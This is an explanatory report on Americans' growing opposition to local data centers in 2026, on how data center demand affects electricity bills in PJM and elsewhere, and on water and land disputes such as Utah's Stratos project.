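| Pew, January 20–26 | 8,512 adults from Pew's standing panel | Are data centers mostly good or mostly bad for the environment, home energy costs and three other things? | Mostly bad for the environment 39%, for energy costs 38% |
| Gallup, March 2–18 | 1,000 adults, random telephone sample | Favor or oppose "construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" | Oppose 71%, favor 27% |
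| Reuters/Ipsos, June 3–8 | 4,531 adults from Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | Oppose or accept a data center in your community | Oppose 57%, okay with it 14% |
| University of Virginia, June | About 3,200 adults nationwide | Favor or oppose "a new data center in your local area to support artificial intelligence" | Oppose 65%, favor about 17% |
| Annenberg, June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens, mostly online, some by phone | Support or oppose new data centers in your area | Oppose 61%, support 14%, neither 25% |
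| Pew, July 20–August 9 | 10,548 adults nationwide | Comfortable or uncomfortable with a new data center in your area | Uncomfortable 60% |

### What a neutral answer does to the numbers

Gallup offered four answers, two in favor and two against, and only about 2% of people gave no opinion. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed local data centers. Its first survey ran in February and March, at almost the same time as Gallup's, and found 21% in support and 49% opposed, which is 22 points less opposition than Gallup found.

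But about 30% of Annenberg's respondents took no side. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed, compared with 72% in Gallup's poll. The neutral option can therefore explain nearly all of the difference between these two polls.

The same calculation works for other surveys. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) describes a November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 members of its online panel. In January and July 2026, the polling firm Public First asked people for Politico about a data center within three miles of their home, BTW Media reports. In August it surveyed 2,007 adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants more data centers built. ITIF published the results in *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026).

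| Poll | Dates | Oppose | Support | Opponents as a share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | November 2025 | 32% | 40% | 44% |
| Public First for Politico | January 2026 | 28% | 37% | 43% |
| Annenberg | February–March | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup | March | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Change Research, local area | April | 65% | 25–26% | 72% |
| Climate Power (2026) | April | 44% | 35% | 56% |
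| Milltown | May | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| Heatmap | May | 71% | 21% | 77% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | June | 57% | 14% | 80% |
| University of Virginia | June | 65% | 17% | 79% |
| Annenberg | June–July | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| Public First for Politico | July | 41% | 24% | 63% |
| Public First for ITIF | August | 46% | 26% | 64% |

Polls by Heatmap, Reuters/Ipsos, the University of Virginia and Annenberg reported opposition of 57% to 71% between May and July. Among people who took a side, opposition ranged only from 77% to 81%.

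This calculation assumes that people in the middle would split the same way as everyone else if they had to pick a side. The Gallup and Annenberg results suggest that they roughly would, but that is only one comparison. Someone who picks a side only because there is no other choice also isn't likely to turn up at a zoning hearing. Polls with a neutral option are probably a better guide to how many people actually object.

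Strong opposition varies less across the polls than total opposition. Gallup put strong opposition at 48%, the University of Virginia at 45% and Annenberg's summer survey at 44%. A SurveyMonkey poll for Decision Desk that TechRadar (2026) covered found 45% strongly opposed and 69% opposed overall. The similar figures suggest that much of the disagreement among these polls comes from people with weak opinions or none. They don't show that strong opposition stayed the same over time, because Gallup asked several months before Annenberg.

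Many people knew little about data centers. In January, 27% of adults were not sure whether data centers were good or bad for local tax revenue, and about another quarter had not heard of data centers at all, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas* (2026). So around half of adults had no opinion on one of the industry's main selling points.

It's less clear whether knowing little about data centers makes people more or less negative about them. A June poll described in CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* found that unfamiliarity added to people's unease, although people tended not to favor a local data center regardless of how much they felt they knew. But in Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026), 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were bad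 for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. Both findings can be true, because someone who has heard little may not want an unfamiliar facility nearby and still not know how it would affect electricity bills.

### Distance, the word "AI" and who answers

Opposition rises as the hypothetical data center gets closer. In Climate Power's poll, voters supported building data centers in the United States by 43% to 34% but opposed having one in their own community by 44% to 35%. Change Research found that 53% opposed data centers nationally, 65% opposed them in their local area and 73–74% opposed them on property near their home. Asking about data centers "near your home" may therefore produce about 8 points more opposition than asking about them "in your area".

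Distance can't explain the low figures, though. Public First asked about a data center within three miles, which is closer than most people's idea of "your area", yet only 41% were opposed in July. Milltown also asked about a data center near home. If distance alone explained the differences, both polls should have found more opposition than Annenberg did.

Change Research also tested the effect of mentioning AI. One version of its April question said that data centers power technologies such as AI, while the other mentioned only storing information and processing data. Opposition to data centers nationally was 55% with AI in the question and 51% without it. If each version went to a random half of the 2,702 voters, that gap is barely larger than sampling error could produce. The two versions gave almost the same results for data centers in the local area or near home.

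A comparison between polls suggests the same thing. The University of Virginia's poll mentioned AI, and opponents made up 79% of those who took a side. Annenberg's description of its question doesn't mention AI, and opponents made up 81%. But Annenberg's respondents were also answering many other questions about AI, so they probably had it in mind anyway.

Other wording may matter more, but it is hard to tell how much. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026), the text of a survey of 1,129 likely voters on June 21–23, describes data centers as "massive", which sounds like a drawback, and "needed to meet the demand driven by artificial intelligence systems", which sounds like a reason to build them. Gallup, the University of Virginia and Rasmussen named no company in their questions, so feelings about a particular developer can't explain the differences among their results.

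Timing explains part of the disagreement. YouGov asked its question in November 2025, before much of the rise in opposition, and opposition in Public First's Politico series rose by 13 points between January and July. But Milltown and Heatmap got different results in the same month, and Public First still found much less opposition than Annenberg in the summer.

The remaining possible explanation is how the polls recruited people. Gallup called a random sample, and Ipsos (2026) used KnowledgePanel, whose members it recruits through randomly selected home addresses. Milltown and YouGov used online panels, and Public First surveyed people online. People who volunteer for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology, but that would explain the disagreement only if people who use AI a lot were much less opposed to data centers. Annenberg found that 60% of heavy users were opposed, compared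 with 64% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month.

Careless answers are another possible explanation, since random clicking pulls results toward an even split. But to turn Annenberg's 81% into Public First's 64%, more than half of the people who took a side would have had to answer at random. Random answers also can't explain Milltown's 47%, because they can't turn a majority into a minority. Online polling alone doesn't explain the gap either, since Change Research also polled online and found 72%. Asking a random sample and a volunteer panel the same question in the same week would help explain the difference. Until someone does that, part of the gap remains unexplained, and the low polls deserve some weight.

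### What opponents say they object to

In April, Gallup asked members of its panel to explain in their own words why they favored or opposed a local data center. Half of the opponents mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. The Washington Times (2026) lists the other reasons as quality of life (22%), living costs (20%), pollution (16%) and other economic effects (14%). Fourteen percent expressed negative views of AI, even though Gallup had told people in its original question that the data center would support AI.

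The University of Virginia got similar results. Opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment", while supporters wrote about jobs, community and the future.

Open-ended questions avoid suggesting answers, but people usually give the first reason that comes to mind or the one that is easiest to defend, which may not be the one that matters most to them. A complaint that a data center uses too much water can also be partly a judgment about AI, since hospitals use a lot of water too and few people would call that a waste.

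When pollsters provide a list, AI comes up much more often. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,000 adults who could tick any number of things they would think about if a company proposed a data center in their community:

- higher energy or water prices: 58.8%
- environmental harm: 50.4%
- AI or automation costing people their jobs: 43.7%
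- society getting worse because of AI: 36.5%

Verasight asked all respondents, not just opponents. A list also reminds people of concerns they might not have raised, and ticking a box takes almost no effort. Gallup's 14% is probably too low as a measure of how many opponents care about AI, and Verasight's 43.7% is probably too high as a measure of how many are mainly motivated by it.

In Gallup's March survey, 78% of adults who worry about the quality of the environment opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who don't. The gap was much smaller for worry about the cost and availability of energy, at 73% and 65%. The YouGov survey found that expected effects on a community's quality of life were twice as important as electricity prices in accounting for support. These results fit poorly with the view of Heatmap's pollster that the opposition is mostly about energy costs, but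 they are correlations, so they don't show which worries cause the opposition.

### Whether dislike of AI drives the opposition

Annenberg's surveys suggest that growing hostility to AI isn't behind the recent rise in opposition to data centers. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to be statistically significant. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about two-thirds.

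Only 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of nonusers, but both groups were about equally opposed to data centers. How much people used AI at the start didn't predict whether they would oppose data centers later.

This is good evidence that a change in general views of AI didn't cause the rise in opposition between spring and summer, but those views may still matter. People who already disliked AI could have learned in those months that it runs in data centers, and come to oppose the centers without changing their opinion of AI. To test this, Annenberg would need to check whether the link between disliking AI and opposing data centers grew stronger.

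ITIF's poll contains the best evidence that people object to AI itself. Respondents supported building more data centers in America for online banking, video streaming and photo storage by 42% to 24%. For data centers used to train AI models, 31% supported building more and 33% were opposed, which puts net support 20 points lower.

Change Research found hardly any effect from mentioning AI, but the two results are compatible. By April 2026, most people may have already assumed that data centers were for AI, so mentioning online banking gave them new information while mentioning AI did not. Mentioning banking or streaming also reminds people of services they use, so some of the 20 points may reflect the appeal of those services rather than dislike of AI. Both differences concern data centers somewhere in the country, while most of the public fights are over local ones.

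Comparisons with other facilities suggest that opposition to data centers goes beyond the usual objections to building nearby. In the same ITIF poll, net support for a data center in the respondent's community was −20, compared with +2 for a power plant or other electric infrastructure and +21 for a warehouse. If nearby land had no other viable use, 49% would rather leave it empty and 33% would rather have a data center. Gallup found that 71% opposed a local data center, while 53% opposed a local nuclear plant.

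In November 2025, before data centers stood out like this, the public seemed to treat them much like any other industrial project. The Salata Institute reports that in the YouGov survey from that month, data centers scored 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), compared with 0.61 for warehouses, 0.57 for car factories and 0.37 for petrochemical plants.

Researchers at Virginia's National Security Institute ran a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), published in October, concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three but judge the AI industry as a whole when they consider a data center. Random assignment makes it unlikely that different kinds of people answered about each facility. But a data center differs from a landfill in many ways besides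 AI, including ownership, staffing and power use. A stronger test would describe the same local building, with the same water and power use, and change only what its computers are for.

Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) found that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centers. They are also more negative about other kinds of development, but the gap is much wider for data centers, so general pessimism can't be the whole explanation. Yet when Public First made people choose between considerations, they focused on resources and costs. Water use mattered most in deciding what sort of data center to build, ahead of permanent jobs.

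The University of Virginia also asked people who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% said they would need more than $1 million. Someone who wants to stop AI altogether has little reason to support a data center in exchange for $10,000. But the question was hypothetical, the group included people with no opinion, and Heatmap has found that most Americans would refuse a payment.

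The most plausible reading is that most opponents object to the resources a data center would use and its effects on the place where they live, and that a low opinion of AI makes them less willing to put up with it. This would explain why opponents talk about water when asked for a reason, and why they are more tolerant of a data center that handles their banking. It also fits Annenberg's results, if what changed in 2026 was people's idea of the drawbacks. The surveys don't prove it, and a minority of opponents clearly object to AI itself.

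### The direction of opinion

Pew's repeated questions show how much views of the costs changed:

| Share of adults who say data centers are mostly bad for | January 2026 | August 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 9 |

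Part of this rise comes from more people having heard of data centers. About three-quarters of adults had heard of them in January, and by August only 12% had not (Pogorelec 2026, *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative*). If opinions among people who had heard of data centers had stayed the same, greater awareness would have raised the share who think data centers harm the environment from 39% to about 46%. The other 8 points must come from more negative opinions. For quality of life, awareness accounts for only about 5 of the 19 points. Among rural residents, the share who think data centers harm the environment rose from 32% to 50%.

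A related AP-NORC poll found that concern about AI's environmental effects had also grown over the past year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Annenberg's measure, which was broader and covered a shorter period, didn't change.

Public opinion of local data centers worsened in every repeated survey, whatever level it started from. In Change Research's polls, opposition to local data centers rose from 26% in March 2025 to 52% in December and 65% in April 2026. Opinion shifted just as sharply in Heatmap's polls. Even in Public First's polls for Politico, which show some of the lowest opposition, support for a data center within three miles of home fell from 37% in January 2026 to 24% in July.

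## How data centers affect electricity bills

By May 2026, 53% of voters in Heatmap's polling blamed new data centers "a lot" for rising electricity prices. Good evidence supports that view in the mid-Atlantic states. The evidence is weaker in much of the rest of the country, where a new data center can even lower other customers' bills. The effect on bills depends mostly on how much spare power a region has and who pays for the new equipment.

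### How a large customer raises other people's bills

Electricity bills cover the costs of producing power, keeping enough power plants ready for the busiest hours, and building and maintaining the grid. A large data center can raise all three costs.

In much of the United States, a grid operator runs a wholesale power market. It uses the cheapest plants first and adds more expensive ones until supply meets demand. The last plant it needs sets the price that every plant receives. A 300 MW data center that runs day and night makes the operator turn to more expensive plants, which raises the price for everyone who buys power in that market. The increase is small if cheap plants are idle, but it can be steep if only a few expensive ones are left.

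Some regions also pay for capacity, which is a plant owner's promise to be available when the grid needs power. PJM Interconnection runs the grid for about 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. It buys capacity by auction, usually about three years ahead, and pays every accepted plant the same price. In July 2026 PJM bought 138,318 MW at $325 per megawatt per day, BTW Media reported, which comes to $16.4 billion for the year.

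Because the price applies to every megawatt, a forecast of a few thousand extra megawatts can raise the cost of the other 130,000 or so. PJM also buys for the demand it expects, so customers can pay for capacity to serve data centers that don't exist yet.

A data center may need a new substation, transmission line or power plant. The utility builds it and asks regulators to let it recover the cost, plus a return on its investment, through customers' rates. Regulators divide the total among households, businesses and industry, often based on how much power each group uses when demand is highest. As a result, other customers can end up paying part of the cost of a line built for one data center.

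### How it can lower them

A utility's existing poles, wires and plants cost roughly the same to own no matter how much electricity it sells, so a new customer that pays a share of those fixed costs leaves less for the others to pay. Edward Burgess of the consulting firm Current Energy Group makes this argument in an opinion article, *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* (Burgess, 2026). If a utility's costs rise by 4% and its sales by 10%, for example, its average rate should fall by about 5%.

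That saving depends on how rates are calculated. Burgess warns that some utilities are asking for rates based on updated costs but older, lower sales. In the same example, this would turn the 5% cut into a 4% increase.

This example uses invented numbers to show both effects. A utility serves one million households, which use 2,000 MW at the busiest hour, and businesses that use another 2,000 MW. Its existing grid costs $600 million a year. A new 1,000 MW data center then requires $1 billion of new lines and substations, which cost $120 million a year to pay off and maintain.

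Before the data center, households use half of the power at the peak, so they pay half of the $600 million, or $25 a month each. Afterward, they use only 40%, and their share of the existing grid falls to $20 a month. What they pay in total depends on the rule for the new equipment:

| Monthly grid cost per household | Before | All customers share the new cost | Data center pays the new cost |
|---|---|---|---|
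| Existing grid | $25 | $20 | $20 |
| New lines and substations | – | $4 | $0 |
| Total | $25 | $24 | $20 |

The choice of rule changes each household's bill by $4 a month, or $48 million a year in total. Even the shared rule, which looks unfair, saves households a little because the data center pays so much of the old cost. But if the new equipment cost $2 billion, each household would pay $28 a month under that rule, $3 more than before.

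The worst case is a data center that closes early or never uses the power it requested. If the one in this example closed after a few years and had no obligation to keep paying, households would cover half of both the old and the new costs, or $30 a month. The example leaves out wholesale power and capacity prices, which could rise even if the data center paid for every new wire.

### What the market monitor found in PJM

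The most detailed estimates come from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. It calculated what PJM's capacity auctions would have cost without data centers. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the July 2026 auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers. That auction covers the year starting in June 2028. Over the last four auctions, the report attributes $29.4 billion to data centers, or 46% of all capacity charges. The data center demand in PJM's forecasts rose from 7,927 MW to 21,470 MW over those auctions.

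Some of the cost of data centers is already on electricity bills. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour, including capacity and transmission. Without data centers' effect on capacity prices, it would have cost $103.40, or 9.7% less. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more each month if its supplier passed on the full difference.

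The half-year figures reflect only the first two of the four auctions, so more charges are still to come. Utility Dive reported that data centers added $6.5 billion to the third auction, whose charges begin in June 2027, so the last two auctions account for about $12.8 billion of the $29.4 billion.

PJM points out that the auction total differs from what customers finally pay, because some suppliers own power plants or have separate contracts. The $29.4 billion is also the increase in charges for all customers, including data centers, so data centers did not shift all of it to others.

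On the other hand, the estimate covers only capacity and leaves out any effect on the price of electricity itself or on transmission (Utility Dive, 2026). PJM's price cap also keeps the estimate lower. The July auction reached the cap and still fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needs for reliability, so the price would presumably have been higher without the cap.

About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion cost in the third auction was for data centers that developers had not yet built. These data centers will pay part of the bill if they open on schedule, but if they don't, other customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

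After the July shortfall, PJM planned an emergency purchase of about 6,800 MW. By November, utilities had cut their forecasts of demand from large customers, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the purchase could be as small as 630 MW, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026).

### Whether PJM itself is to blame

The research firm SemiAnalysis blames PJM more than data centers for higher bills. Its August 2026 paper *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimated that errors in PJM's version would cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The paper also argues that the design of PJM's auction was the main reason bills in the region rose by about 20%. SemiAnalysis sells research on the AI industry and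 access to its energy model, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but its claim about PJM's model could still be right.

New Jersey's utility regulator sees some truth in both explanations. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi et al., 2026) attributes PJM's expected growth in demand largely to data centers, citing a forecast that summer peak demand will rise from 156,000 MW in 2026 to 183,000 MW by 2030. But it also finds that obstacles outside the market stop companies from building power plants fast enough to keep up.

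The $12 billion estimate is based on what would happen with a better model, and the $29.4 billion estimate on what would happen without data centers, so they aren't competing shares of one total. A surge in demand raises prices most where new supply is slow to arrive, so the same increase can require both data centers and PJM's failings. This matters politically because either fixing PJM or stopping construction would help customers, even without the other.

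### Storms, fuel and old equipment

Data centers are only one reason bills have gone up. Utilities have also been replacing worn-out poles and wires, repairing storm damage and, in California, spending heavily to prevent wildfires. Natural gas prices affect power prices in most regions. How much each factor contributes varies so much between states that a national percentage would be a poor guide to anyone's bill, but the market monitor's figures allow a rough estimate for PJM.

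| Part of PJM's wholesale cost | First half of 2025, per MWh | First half of 2026, per MWh | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $49.21 | $72.68 | 61% |
| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 | 34% |
| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 | 3% |
| Other | $1.73 | $2.32 | 2% |
| Total | $76.16 | $114.50 | 100% |

The total rose by about $38. Even if all of the $11 that Monitoring Analytics attributes to data centers was new in 2026, it would explain only 29% of the increase. Higher energy prices explain most of the rest, and winter was a major reason for them. Energy cost $155 per megawatt-hour in January, compared with $40 in March. January accounted for 42% of the half-year's energy spending but only 20% of the electricity used.

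Data centers use power fairly steadily through the year, so they alone can't explain such a sharp winter peak. Cold weather and the higher fuel prices it brings are more likely causes. But data centers leave the grid with less spare power on cold days, so they may have contributed to the January spike. The 29% is therefore an upper limit on their effect through capacity, but not on their total effect.

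These are wholesale costs, which make up only part of a household's bill. They exclude most spending on local wires and storm repairs, so the table's transmission row understates how much customers pay for aging equipment.

### The evidence from the rest of the country

Nationally, growing demand has often gone along with lower prices. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, tracks retail prices and their causes in each state. Its December 2025 presentation *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser, 2025) concludes that the effect on prices "could go either way". The presentation also shows that in 2024 three-quarters of the population in the lower 48 states lived where the average price was under 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, while prices in California and the Northeast were much higher.

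High prices and new data centers don't always occur in the same places. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consulting firm E3, describes a case of very large rate increases alongside falling electricity use, and says that the laboratory's study found similar results everywhere except in the PJM region. The review also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that looked at a subset of US counties before and after their first data center arrived. Rates rose slightly on average. This tests the effect more directly than comparing states does, but a county's first data center is often much smaller than the campuses that companies are building now.

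Past prices may also be a poor guide to how data centers will affect bills. Retail electricity prices rose 2.5% faster than inflation in 2025, after roughly matching it for years, according to the laboratory's figures in E&E News' *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*. Analysts told the outlet that the increase pointed to a wider shift, because new demand used to lower prices. One year of data can't show that data centers caused the change, but the old pattern depended on utilities having spare power plants and wires, and PJM, at least, has a shortage.

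A Bloomberg analysis from September 2025 is probably the best-known evidence for a national effect. It compared wholesale electricity prices at thousands of points on the grid with prices five years earlier. Prices had risen by as much as 267% in areas near data centers, and more than 70% of the points where prices rose were within 50 miles of significant data center activity.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds. The 267% is the largest increase, not a typical one, and the comparison starts in 2020, when the pandemic had pushed power prices unusually low. The 50-mile radius is also wide. Pew found that 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center, so the areas within 50 miles must include most of the places where people use a lot of power. Prices could have risen there for many other reasons.

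The effect on bills is probably largest where supply is tight and customers share one capacity price, as in PJM. It should be smallest where a utility has power to spare and the data center pays for its own connection. Many utilities in the Southeast own their power plants and don't buy capacity at auction. For their household customers, the main risk is that regulators approve new plants for data centers that never arrive or don't pay enough.

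### Special rates for large customers

State regulators have responded mainly with large-load tariffs, which set separate rates and conditions for very big users. These tariffs typically require a long contract, a minimum monthly payment, a financial guarantee and a fee for leaving early. They are meant to prevent the worst case in the example above, in which a data center leaves and households have to cover the cost.

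In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission ordered new large data centers served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests for service then fell from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW. A drop this large suggests that many developers had requested power they were not sure they would use, though some of the withdrawn projects may have been real.

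An approved tariff, unlike a promise, is binding, and a utility can bill a customer under it. A state tariff can assign the cost of a substation to the data center that needs it, but it can't stop that data center's demand from raising prices in a regional auction, which is under federal oversight. Because AEP Ohio is part of PJM, which runs such an auction, an Ohio household can be well protected from substation costs and still pay for higher auction prices.

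On September 16, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. The bill covers customers that need 100 MW or more of power. State regulators would only have to consider making these customers pay the full cost of the plants and lines built to serve them and provide financial guarantees, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*.

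Because the bill uses the word "consider", a state could hold a proceeding and decide against the change. Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* quotes Representative Evans, who promoted the bill in committee, as saying that it "does not impose a federal mandate". *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reports that the research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already happening in the states, and was unlikely to pass the Senate before the midterm elections. The near-unanimous vote is better evidence of how worried politicians are about electricity bills than evidence that those bills will change.

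### The White House pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, buy or fund enough new generation to cover their data centers' demand. They also promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect those centers, without passing the costs on to households or other businesses, according to POWER Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. A similar pledge did best in Milltown's poll two months later.

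Companies don't have to keep the pledge, so it can't guarantee that AI will grow without raising families' electricity costs, although the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) says it "ensures" this. *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* (2026), by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes the approach as "industry self-commitment rather than new statutory mandates." A company's promise becomes enforceable only if it goes into a contract with a utility or a tariff that regulators approve.

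On July 23, President Trump expanded the pledge. Twenty-three governors and 187 utilities and data center developers signed, including Duke Energy, Southern Company and Equinix, according to Tom's Hardware's *President Trump expands AI data center ‘ratepayer protection pledge’* (2026). *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026) reports that most Republican governors were signing, while Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them. The utilities matter more than the governors because they write the contracts and propose the rates, but signing doesn't commit them to any particular rate.

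Mike Jacobs, an energy analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, writes in *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not* (2026) that no single politician or agency can keep all data center costs out of household bills. He says utilities and data center companies could do it themselves but have passed up many chances.

The July capacity auction partly supports that criticism. PJM held it more than four months after the seven companies signed the pledge, and data centers still added $6.3 billion to a bill that all customers share. This could happen even if the companies kept their word. The pledge's two main promises cover new power plants and grid upgrades, and neither directly offsets this increase in the capacity price. Until a company's new plant opens, its data centers compete with everyone else for the existing supply.

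### The dispute over PJM's next auction

Monitoring Analytics wants to take data centers out of the main capacity auction and have them buy capacity in a separate one. Their demand would then raise only the price they pay. The monitor has also proposed that new data centers sign 15-year contracts for new generation.

The White House made a similar promise for PJM in January 2026. *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (White House, 2026) says the intervention there would ensure that large technology companies pay for the power plants and infrastructure they need "whether they use it or not". But the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved only part of PJM's plan for an emergency purchase because of concerns about who would pay. PJM then postponed the purchase, which it had planned to begin on September 30, according to *FERC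 chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026).

On November 18, state consumer advocates asked PJM to delay its next regular auction, due on December 9. Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026) reports that the market monitor also wanted a delay. PJM's board refused. The advocates for Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio then asked FERC for a separate auction for data center demand. They warned that it might be impossible to undo the results or refund customers later, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026).

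PJM replied that this was too big a change to make less than two weeks before an auction, and that uncertainty about data centers was no different from other uncertainty in its forecasts. It also said that the price cap protects customers, and that leaving out data center demand could mean buying too little power. The last point is reasonable if the data centers get built. But PJM's comparison with ordinary forecasting is hard to accept after utilities' revisions cut the possible emergency purchase by about 90% within months. At the beginning of December, the auction was still set for the 9th and still included data center demand.

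## Local disputes over water, noise and land

Water use, noise and lost farmland mostly affect people near a data center, while a higher capacity price affects everyone on the same grid. In 2026 there were disputes over proposed data centers in two dry western counties, Box Elder in Utah and Imperial in California. Because the projects had not yet been built, most of the figures are forecasts by one side or the other.

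### How cooling uses water

Computer chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center has to get rid of about as much energy as it takes in. Many operators do this by spraying water into the air or over coils, where it carries heat away as it evaporates. WAMC's *California’s thirsty data centers* (2026) puts the water use of the largest data centers at 1 to 5 million gallons a day, with more in summer.

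A calculation from basic physics gives a similar figure. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, and 1 MW of heat is 86,400 megajoules a day, so removing all of it by evaporation takes about 36,000 kilograms of water, or 9,500 gallons. Cooled this way, a 330 MW data center, the size proposed in Imperial County, would need about 3.1 million gallons a day at full power.

Closed-loop cooling carries heat from the chips to radiators or chillers and sends the same liquid back. Little water evaporates, but the fans and compressors use more electricity, especially on hot days. A system described as closed-loop can still evaporate water if the loop around the chips passes its heat to an outdoor evaporative cooling tower.

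Generating the extra electricity can also use water. Many power plants boil water to drive a turbine and evaporate more water to cool the steam, so a data center can save water on site while a power plant elsewhere uses more.

Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus planned by Oracle and OpenAI in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows how much a data center's power source can affect its water use. After a newspaper reported that the campus would need a million gallons of water a day, Oracle switched from natural gas turbines to fuel cells, which generate electricity without combustion, according to WNYC's *Worries over water*. Oracle (2026) now expects to need about 11 million gallons to fill the systems once and 168,000 gallons a year for maintenance.

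Those figures exclude water used for construction. In August, the Center for Biological Diversity's *New Mexico Supreme Court Asked to Stop Illegal Water Use* (2026) reported that more than 103 million gallons had been pumped from a new well for construction since April. That is over 600 times the water Oracle expects to use each year for maintenance, although construction happens only once.

### The Stratos project in Box Elder County

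Box Elder County is a rural part of northwestern Utah with just under 60,000 people. The Stratos project there comes from O'Leary Digital, founded by Paul Palandjian and Kevin O'Leary, the Canadian businessman known from *Shark Tank*. In May, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described it as a $100 billion project covering 40,000 acres and using 9 gigawatts of power. That is more than twice as much power as all of Utah uses, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *At contentious meeting, Box Elder County OKs massive data center project* (2026). The company's public partner is the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state agency that promotes economic development with a military element.

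Carlisle (2026) reported that the three county commissioners had two meetings about the Stratos data center before the public heard of it. The only formal public comment came on April 22, when the proposal first appeared on the commission's agenda, and many residents later told The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) that they hadn't known about it then. About 80 people protested the following week, complaining about water use, energy demand and the lack of any real chance to comment.

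On May 4, hundreds of people packed a building at the Box Elder County fairgrounds. KPCW's *Box Elder signs off on contentious data center* (2026) describes protesters yelling "People over profit!" and Commissioner Boyd Bingham replying, "For hell's sakes, grow up." The commissioners walked out, saying they would continue by video call, and unanimously approved two resolutions allowing the data center to go ahead. They cited property rights, jobs and national security. Commissioner Lee Perry later said the commissioners had little power to refuse because the county had no rules for data centers and much of its land was unzoned.

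Opponents tried to put the resolutions to a public vote. The county attorney decided the resolutions were administrative actions, not new laws, so the state's referendum law didn't apply, according to KSL's *Box Elder County officials rebuff effort to force ballot questions*. Opponents challenged that decision in court. In June, O'Leary agreed to a much smaller footprint, and the commission adopted a 180-day moratorium that exempted Stratos. Bingham and Perry lost their Republican primaries that month, partly because of the project.

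In October, KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead* reported that the project was moving forward with three lawsuits pending, and that O'Leary Digital would limit the first phase to 1.5 gigawatts of generation after feedback from Governor Spencer Cox. Two weeks later, the company applied to take over a ranch's irrigation water. KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center* describes a plan for 11 clusters of data centers and 7.5 gigawatts of gas-fired power.

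At full size, the project would divert up to 1,712 acre-feet of water a year (about 560 million gallons) and consume 987 acre-feet of it (about 320 million gallons). A 2.5-mile pipeline would carry the unused water toward the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Five environmental groups filed a formal protest on December 1, arguing that the project would take water that would otherwise reach the lake (KSL, *Environmental groups file challenge to Stratos data center water-use application*).

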